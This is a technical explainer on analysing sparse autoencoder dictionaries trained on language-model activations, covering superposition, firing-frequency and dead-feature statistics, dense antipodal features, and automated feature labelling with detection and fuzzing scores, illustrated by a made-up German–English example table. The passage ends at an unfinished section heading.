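# Automated analysis of sparse autoencoder dictionaries: statistics, concept matching, clustering and reports

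## What is a sparse autoencoder dictionary, and why analyse it as a whole?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so a dictionary looks like a rough inventory of what the model represents. The largest dictionaries hold millions of features, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore analyse them by machine, using summary statistics, automatic labels, matching against lists of known concepts, clustering, comparison between dictionaries, and maps.

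### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) commonly work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, or on the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes tokens one at a time.

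Reading an activation entry by entry mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

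Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network was trained to compress five input properties into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were usually absent, it represented more than two. This causes interference, because one property's presence looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but rare properties seldom occur together, so the resulting error stays low.

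It is less certain whether large models do the same. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several properties do not prove superposition, because training can favour them without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. So there is good reason to look for directions instead of neurons, but much weaker reason to assume that a model has some definite, large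 number of them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the two aims

Write $x$ for the activation vector of one token. The encoder computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's vector of encoder weights, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A feature fires on a token when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

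$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the thing it adds to the reconstruction when active, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over a great many tokens. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

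The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards sparsity, meaning few and small activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE may give up for it. (The length $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.)

This penalty also pulls all activations towards zero, including those of features that should fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature values for each token, a design known as TopK. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features directly. Anyone reading a dictionary's statistics should know which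 design produced it. In a TopK dictionary with $k$ = 32, for example, 32 features describe each token because $k$ was set to 32, so that count is not evidence about the model.

### Features and concepts

Neither part of the loss rewards features that a person would recognise, so how well the SAE's units match human concepts has to be checked after training.

Here, a feature is one learned unit of an SAE, with its activation values and its decoder direction. A concept is a property that people can describe, such as "German text" or, for a model of proteins, "zinc-binding site". Usage varies in the literature. McDougall and colleagues call the learned units latents, to avoid confusing them with the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's representations. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally influence the model's behaviour in relation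 to it, so under their definition an SAE unit is only a candidate feature. They also allow concepts for which humans have no name.

Calling a feature "the Arabic feature" is therefore a hypothesis with two parts that can be tested separately, that the text is Arabic when the feature fires and that the feature fires when the text is Arabic. Bricken and colleagues tested both for one feature in their small model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% among the feature's weakest activations to 98% among its strongest. The evidence that the feature fires whenever the text is Arabic was weaker, since it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature fired instead. When they removed the feature's contribution while the model was running, the model's predictions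 of Arabic text got worse, so the feature affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

Few features get this treatment. Researchers more often name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly, and the name can be misleading. The best-known feature in Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, has the Golden Gate Bridge in essentially all of its strongest examples, while its weaker activations include similar bridges and tourist attractions. The forum critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns the strongest activations and the other concerns all of them. When researchers count features by name, the total is ambiguous in the same way.

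### The records behind every analysis

Nearly all the methods use one or more of four kinds of data. The weights are an encoder vector and a decoder direction for each feature, fixed once training ends. The activation table has a row for each token in a text sample and a column for each feature, and each cell holds the feature's value on that token. The labels are short descriptions of the features, which a language model now usually writes. Outside annotations are facts about the text that come from somewhere other than the SAE, such as the language of each sentence or the part of speech of each word.

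A made-up dictionary of five features, run on eight tokens of English and German, shows all of these except the encoder vectors. Its activations have three dimensions.

| Token | Annotation: German? | F1 "German text" | F2 "rivers" | F3 "water and ice" | F4 "end of sentence" | F5 (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danube | no | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| freezes | no | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
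| . | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Die | yes | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donau | yes | 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| friert | yes | 2.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| . | yes | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| *Decoder direction* | | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

For the "Danube" row, with the constant vector set to zero, the decoder computes 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.2 × (0, 1, 0) + 1.1 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 5.08, 0.66). If the model's actual activation was (0.5, 5.0, 0.9), the squared error is about 0.07.

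Comparing F1 with the annotation column tests F1's label. F1 fires on four tokens, three of them German, and misses "Donau". Ignoring all values below 0.5 removes the false positive on "Danube" but not the miss, so how accurate the label appears depends partly on the chosen cut-off.

The decoder directions allow a comparison that needs no text at all. The standard measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

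which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. F2 and F3 score 0.8, and they also fire together on both names of the river. F1 and F4 score 0, yet they too fire together, on the last full stop. Two features can thus be related in the table and unrelated in the weights, and a clustering method will give different groups depending on which record it starts from.

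F5 never fires, but eight tokens are too few to tell whether it is dead or just rare. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead only if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The choice of text also affects whether the other features fire. If we replaced the two sentences with a paragraph of tax law, the "rivers" column would probably be blank, even though the weights would be the same.

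Real tables are very large, and almost all their cells are zero. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fire on any one token. A table covering 10 million tokens would have more than 300 trillion cells, with fewer than 3 billion above zero.

### From four features to millions

Early work examined features one at a time. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million. They examined four features in depth, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), which they said they chose because they were easy to analyse. To learn about the typical feature,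 one author scored the interpretability of 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They described the procedure as labour-intensive, and for larger samples they already used a language model to write and test the descriptions.

The next year, dictionaries became too large for any such procedure. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. In June, Gao and colleagues reported one of 16 million for GPT-4. These totals include dead features. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, which leaves about 12 million. By the same 10-million-token test, only 7% were dead in the 16-million dictionary, which leaves nearly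 15 million. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to look through the 12 million.

For some time, outsiders could do little with dictionaries this large because neither Claude 3 Sonnet nor GPT-4 is open. The main public resource for larger models is now Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company says it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total to make it. McDougall and colleagues describe its contents. Every layer of every model has SAEs at three places (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), with roughly 16,000 or 256,000 features and two levels of sparsity. Four layers in each model have a wider range of sizes, up to a million features on the residual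 stream. Each dictionary also has a version adapted to the chat-tuned form of the same model. The release includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding a single activation. Its licence permits reuse.

Variation among dictionaries is useful for dictionary-wide analysis. A researcher can compare dictionaries of different sizes or sparsity for the same model and layer. Some settings also have copies that differ only in the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. McDougall and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed measure of whether an SAE, or any one of its features, is good, and this warning applies to all of these comparisons.

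### Questions that need the whole dictionary

Some questions, such as how many features deal with a given subject, can't be answered by studying a single feature. One of the larger dictionaries in Bricken and colleagues' study had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context, and examining any one of them would not have revealed the others. Even a complete count covers only what the SAE captured. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Gao and colleagues instead measured the gap by replacing GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing budget.

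Judging how common a feature is also requires the whole dictionary, since a firing rate means little without the rates of other features for comparison. The same is true of studying how features are related. Features may share a direction or fire on the same passages, and one broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether language models contain families of features that work together in specialised roles, somewhat like organs in a body.

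Training an SAE a second time may not produce the same list of features. Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart of their Arabic feature in a second model trained from a different seed, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. This is some evidence that the Arabic feature is reproducible, but it is little evidence about the other few thousand features. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a new seed, often fewer than half of its features reappear.

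## Which statistics describe a whole dictionary?

The easiest way to describe a dictionary is to compute a few numbers for every feature and look at how they vary across features. Most of these numbers can be computed directly from the activation table, so nobody has to label a feature first. Researchers use them mainly to find faults in an SAE, but some values that look like faults have other causes.

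### Firing frequency and L0

A feature's firing frequency, or density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. In a sample of $N$ tokens, feature $i$ has the frequency

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the feature fires on token $t$ and 0 if it does not. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. It counts the same firings along the rows of the table instead of down the columns, so it equals the sum of all the frequencies:

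$$L_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0]=\sum_i p_i$$

In the made-up table of Danube sentences, the five frequencies are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1.5. Counting by rows gives the same result: 12 firings on eight tokens, or 1.5 firings per token.

The features' frequencies add up to L0, so their mean is L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. In a TopK dictionary, $k$ fixes L0 and therefore the mean frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes one with 4,096 features and $k$ = 32, whose mean frequency was 0.78%, which matches 32/4,096.

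The distribution of firing rates across features is more informative than their mean. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial activations whose true features are known, has roughly 16,000 true features with base firing rates from 0.05% to 40%. Its L0 of 34 implies a mean firing rate of about 0.2%, so the highest base rate is nearly 200 times the mean.

Researchers therefore plot frequencies as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, nearly every feature would fall into the first bar. A log scale gives every tenfold difference in frequency the same width, so a cluster of very rare features or a tail of very frequent ones becomes visible.

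The mean activation when active measures how strongly a feature fires, which frequency does not measure. It averages the feature's values over only the tokens where it fires. In the Danube table, F1 ("German text") fires on four of the eight tokens with a mean of 2.05, and F2 ("rivers") fires on two with a mean of 4.05. Averaging over all eight tokens hides this difference, giving 1.03 for F1 and 1.01 for F2. If a feature fires often but weakly, many of its values may be just above zero, and a slightly higher cut-off would then make it look much rarer.

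### One dictionary in numbers

Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing SAE features. Its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives statistics for one dictionary from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. The dictionary has 16,384 JumpReLU features trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The sparsity figures come from 4,096,000 tokens of the Pile, a large public mixture of web pages, books, papers and code.

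The page lists an L0 of 80.47 and an L1 of 532. Dividing the L0 by the dictionary's 16,384 features gives a mean firing frequency of 0.49%, or about once in 200 tokens. L1 is usually defined as the average sum of all feature values on a token, which would make the average value of a firing feature 532/80.47, or about 6.6. The most frequent features dominate this average because it is taken over firings, not features.

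Another group of numbers measures how much of the activation the dictionary captures. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|x_t-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the guess. This dictionary scores 0.75, so its features leave a quarter of the variance unexplained.

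The damage to the model's predictions looks smaller. Gemma's average prediction loss is 2.94 with its own activations and 3.05 with the SAE's reconstructions in their place. The page also lists a loss of 12.44 for when the activations are ablated (knocked out altogether), and it converts the three numbers into a score:

$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94}\approx 0.99$$

That score looks better than it should because the comparison is so weak. A model guessing uniformly among 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma's vocabulary, would have a loss of about 12.44. Before rescaling, the loss rises by 0.11, which means the model assigns the correct next token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average.

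An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still increase the loss by missing something the model relies on, because the model is more sensitive to some errors than to others. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random errors to activations in language models and found that the size of an error only weakly predicted the change in loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the error's direction.

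### Effects on output tokens

The weights supply a further statistic. A model turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix gives one number $\ell_v$ per vocabulary token, which estimates how far the feature directly raises or lowers that token's score. The skewness of these numbers measures whether they have a long tail on one side:

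$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v(\ell_v-\bar{\ell})^3}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_v(\ell_v-\bar{\ell})^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose it is 1,000 tokens. A feature that raises ten tokens by 1 and leaves the rest alone has a skewness of about 9.8, and lowering them by 1 instead gives −9.8. A feature that raises exactly half of the tokens by 1 has a skewness of 0, although its effect is just as systematic. Ranking a dictionary by skewness therefore finds features that promote or suppress a small set of tokens, but misses those that split the vocabulary in half. For a feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate also leaves out the effect of the 13 later layers that process the activation before the model produces an output.

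### Dead or rare

A dead feature wastes part of the dictionary, so researchers want to count them, but even a large sample can make a rare feature look dead. Take a feature that fires once in ten million tokens. Its chance of appearing at all among the 4,096,000 tokens of Neuronpedia's sample is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{4{,}096{,}000}\approx 0.34$$

Of 300 working features this rare, about 200 would look dead. The calculation also assumes that firings are independent. In practice, a feature for an obscure subject fires many times in one document and nowhere else, which lowers its chance of appearing.

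The same limit affects the histogram. The smallest nonzero frequency this sample can produce is 1/4,096,000, or −6.6 on the log scale, but the axis on Neuronpedia's page runs down to −10. Any feature plotted to the left of −6.6 must be one that never fired in the sample, drawn at a placeholder value because zero has no logarithm.

Studies also define "dead" differently, so their counts of dead features are not comparable. Templeton and colleagues tested for dead features over 10 million tokens and the text-to-speech study over one million, while Olmo and colleagues counted a feature as dead after five consecutive batches without firing. The Neuronpedia page contains a second standard in the settings for its labelling test, which list a "dead latent threshold" of 15 on 2,000,000 tokens. If that is a minimum number of firings, as it appears to be, the test skips any feature that fires less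 than about once in 133,000 tokens.

Even with one fixed definition, the number of dead features depends on the SAE's settings. A lower L0 means fewer active features per input, so each feature has fewer chances to activate. In Olmo and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small, 98% of features were dead at an L0 of 3, 81% at an L0 of 10 and 26% at an L0 of 64.

The shape of the model's activations matters as well. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no features died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to the average activation, $\mu$. At the start of training, before the ReLU, a feature's value is

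$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts 10 below zero and never fires, while one with a weight of +0.01 starts 10 above zero and fires on every input. A feature that never fires receives no training signal through its encoder, so it tends to stay dead.

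Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, which compares the size of the average activation with the size of its variation. In their model, the share of features whose values never rise above zero at the start of training is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of inputs checked. The sample size is part of the formula. For $\gamma$ = 2, checking 10 million inputs instead of 100,000 lowers the predicted share from 1.7% to 0.5%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ ranked the observed death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for this kind of death and 0.89 for features that lose the TopK competition.

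When they subtracted $\mu$ from the activations first, the share of AlphaFold3 features dead at the start of training fell from 98% to under 5%, which supports their explanation. The dead features are therefore not evidence that AlphaFold3 represents fewer things than GPT-2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a low count of dead features shows only how fully an SAE uses its dictionary, but not whether the live features are also features of the model.

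### The text sample

Firing frequencies describe a dictionary and a body of text together. If a share $s$ of the sample is German and the rest is English, a feature's frequency is

$$p = s\,p_{\text{German}}+(1-s)\,p_{\text{English}}$$

A feature's firing frequency depends on the mix of text in the sample, so two frequency histograms are comparable only if they come from the same mixture. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of German tokens and 0.01% of English ones. Its frequency is 0.04% in a sample that is 0.1% German and 3% in a sample that is 10% German, about 75 times higher, with no change to the model or the SAE. The same effect occurs with code, legal text or chat transcripts.

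Changing the text can change what a feature responds to as well as how often it fires. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, took a GPT-2 small dictionary trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and ran it on other text. One feature fired sparsely on the training text, on French loan words, but widely on French Wikipedia. Another responded to islands and beaches in the training text but fired inside nested indentation in code. A name based on one kind of text could therefore be badly wrong for another.

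He also offers a test for whether text is too far from the training data. He proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature fires only when some other feature is active. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, he found no pair that broke his conditions on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, the test can reveal a mismatch but can't prove a match.

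### Features that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Dense features are at the other end of the histogram. By a common convention, they fire on more than 10% of tokens. They are hard to describe: EleutherAI, a research group, found in two dictionaries that features with low-scoring labels fired more often than the rest. They also look like failures, because SAEs are meant to be sparse, and some developers have added penalties to SAE training to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect something in the model.

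Their first evidence is geometric. Dense features tend to come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are nearly opposite. For each feature $i$ they computed a score from its most opposed partner:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left[\cos(w_i,w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)\right]$$

When two features have opposite encoder vectors and opposite decoder directions, both cosines are near −1, so their product is near 1. Two copies of the same feature would also score 1, but the team checked for copies and found none. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

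A pair makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE's feature values can't go below zero, so one feature covers the positive side and its partner covers the negative side. Dorrell derived the same arrangement for an idealised SAE that encodes a single number. When the penalty on activations is very small, a quantity that is active less than half the time gets one feature, and one that is active more often gets an antipodal pair. The pairing therefore comes from the SAE, even if the quantity belongs to the model.

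Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense features regardless of the data. They took a dictionary for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense features span, and set that part of every activation to zero. A new SAE trained on the altered activations learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense features. They got the same result with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features settled within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

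This is good evidence that dense features depend on something specific in the activations, but it does not show what that is. The comparison matched the number of features removed, but may not have matched the amount of variance removed. Zeroing a subspace also deletes any large constant offset in it, and Simon and colleagues showed that an offset alone can make features fire on everything. The antipodal pairs are evidence against that explanation for most dense features, because a constant offset needs one feature that is always on, while paired features fire at different times. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two features in a pair never fire together. It also reports that dense features are unusually similar to the SAE's constant vector, so an offset may account for some of them.

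Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the feature follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The current topic within one text | When steering changes which topic the model's continuation fits, the change goes the intended way over 75% of the time |
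| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies along the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share an initial |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
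| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

One pair of features in the context-binding class responded to different topics in different texts. In one text, a feature at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its antipodal partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, one of the two fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The team steered the model by adding one feature's direction while it generated text, and a second language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current rather than a fixed concept, although the team could not rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to describe.

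The nullspace features mostly promote odd tokens that were rare in the training data, so they would look useless if judged by their effects on output tokens. But one pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing this pair made the model's predictions more certain, and much of this effect vanished when the step that rescales the final activation was frozen. The model appears to use this pair to adjust its confidence. Removing other nullspace features had almost no effect.

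The classes appear at different depths. Features for sentence and paragraph position appear before layer 10, and many of the meaningful-word features are in the first few layers. Context-binding features are in the middle layers, and alphabet features become dense only in the last layer. The share of dense features stays almost constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The directions that dense features span overlap strongly among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differ from each other and from the last few layers.

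At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet features make up 20% of all dense features, so there are about 105 in total. Dense features are under 1% of the dictionary, but together they contribute at least 10 to its L0.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that even a real dense quantity may be spread across several SAE features that each capture it poorly. High frequency alone therefore does not show whether a feature is meaningful or faulty.

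Dense features also complicate any average over a dictionary. The standard practice is to score the interpretability of a random sample of features and report the mean. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues object that a few features that fire often and are hard to interpret barely lower this mean, and they explore weighting each score by firing frequency. In the layer-12 dictionary, a feature that fired on 40% of tokens would get 1/16,384 of the weight in the plain average, but about 1/200 in the weighted one.

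## How does every feature get a label, and how reliable are counts of labels?

Firing rates don't show what features are about, so researchers need labels to count how many deal with medicine or with grammar. They usually have a language model write these labels. Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, introduced the method for neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, asked it for a short description, and checked whether GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this method to SAEs and checked the descriptions with much less computation. Later studies often start from their procedure.

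### Writing the label

Labeling starts by filling in the activation table. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, through each model and recorded where every feature fired. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on this sample, so they had no examples to base a label on. When the team switched to text from the Pile, which is closer to what the SAE was trained on, only 1% never fired.

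For each remaining feature, the program picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens that activate the feature, lists the activation strengths underneath, and sends everything to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model is instructed to describe the common pattern briefly, without listing alternative guesses. Because the passages are short, a feature that depends on text a page earlier will probably get a poor label. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering took much longer and hardly improved the labels.

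### Detection and fuzzing

The model will produce a label for almost any set of passages, so each label needs a test. In detection scoring, a language model acting as scorer reads the label and five new passages, and judges for each passage whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing scoring, the passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the label fits the marked tokens. To compare labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength, and 100 in which it does not. With equal numbers of each kind, the score is

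$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left(\text{share of firing passages accepted}+\text{share of non-firing passages rejected}\right)$$

and guessing scores 0.5.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. In the made-up Danube table, F1 has the label "German text" but fires weakly on the English word "Danube", so in detection the scorer would wrongly reject the English sentence. In fuzzing, a scorer shown the German sentence with only "Donau" marked would wrongly accept it, because F1 does not fire on that word.

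For the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Randomly chosen labels scored 0.51 on both, and labels for an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54. So the labels carry information about when the features fire. The scores are weaker evidence that the model learned the features, since researchers have reported similar scores for SAEs trained on models with random weights.

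The scores agree moderately well with human judgement. People rated on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Simulation, an older method that predicts the activation on every token, reached 0.60 but required much more computation.

One label can also score very differently on different tests. A label for a layer 8 feature, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature fires on "is" in certain sentences, so the label identifies the right kind of word, but nearly every passage contains such a verb and the scorer could not tell which passages activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a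 marked link from other marked text but could not predict which part of the link activates the feature.

### Too narrow and too broad

The choice of example passages strongly affects the label. Using only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to give a narrow label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". The model wrote a label about things that separate or protect when given only the strongest examples, and this label scored 0.74 on detection. When given examples across all strengths, it wrote a label that included enthusiasts and the television character, which scored 0.93.

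A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For a second feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Wider sampling produced better labels on average, but a pipeline that uses one sampling rule for every feature will mislabel some.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) show that narrow labels can miss many of the passages on which a feature fires. They looked for features in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one of 15 languages, and had GPT-4.1 label each from its 40 strongest examples. They then tested the labels on activations of every strength. Precision, the share of the scorer's "yes" answers that were right, averaged 0.85. Recall, the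 share of firing passages that the scorer found, averaged only 0.64. One of the features fires mainly on Japanese text but also responds strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words, so a label written from its strongest examples could easily describe the wrong language.

Labels that are too broad are harder to detect, because the non-firing passages are usually random text. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when the word means a financial institution. Few random passages contain "bank" in any sense, so the label "the word bank" would score nearly as well as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues suggest using harder test passages, on which features with similar decoder directions fire. They cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from its near neighbours.

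Testing with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages also makes labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose a label has a score of 0.80, with the scorer correct on 80% of each kind of passage, and the feature fires in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 80 of the 100 in which the feature fires and 1,980 of the 9,900 in which it does not. The feature would fire in only about 4% of the accepted passages.

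*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls clarity, using a newer test from Puri and colleagues. A language model writes new passages from the label, and the researchers check whether the feature fires more strongly on them than on random text. A label that is too broad scores badly because the feature doesn't fire strongly on many of the new passages, while a slightly narrow label scores well. Detection has the opposite bias, so using both tests is more useful than using either alone.

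All of these tests ask when a feature fires, and some features are easier to describe by what they do to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one whose activation makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they generate text with and without an intervention on the feature, and measure how much more likely the label becomes:

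$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{text with intervention})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{text without it})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives the label after reading the text. Strong interventions can get high scores by making the model repeat a few words, so comparisons need interventions of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than others on this measure. A researcher who discards every feature with a low detection score will therefore lose some that have a clear effect.

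### The price of a labelled dictionary

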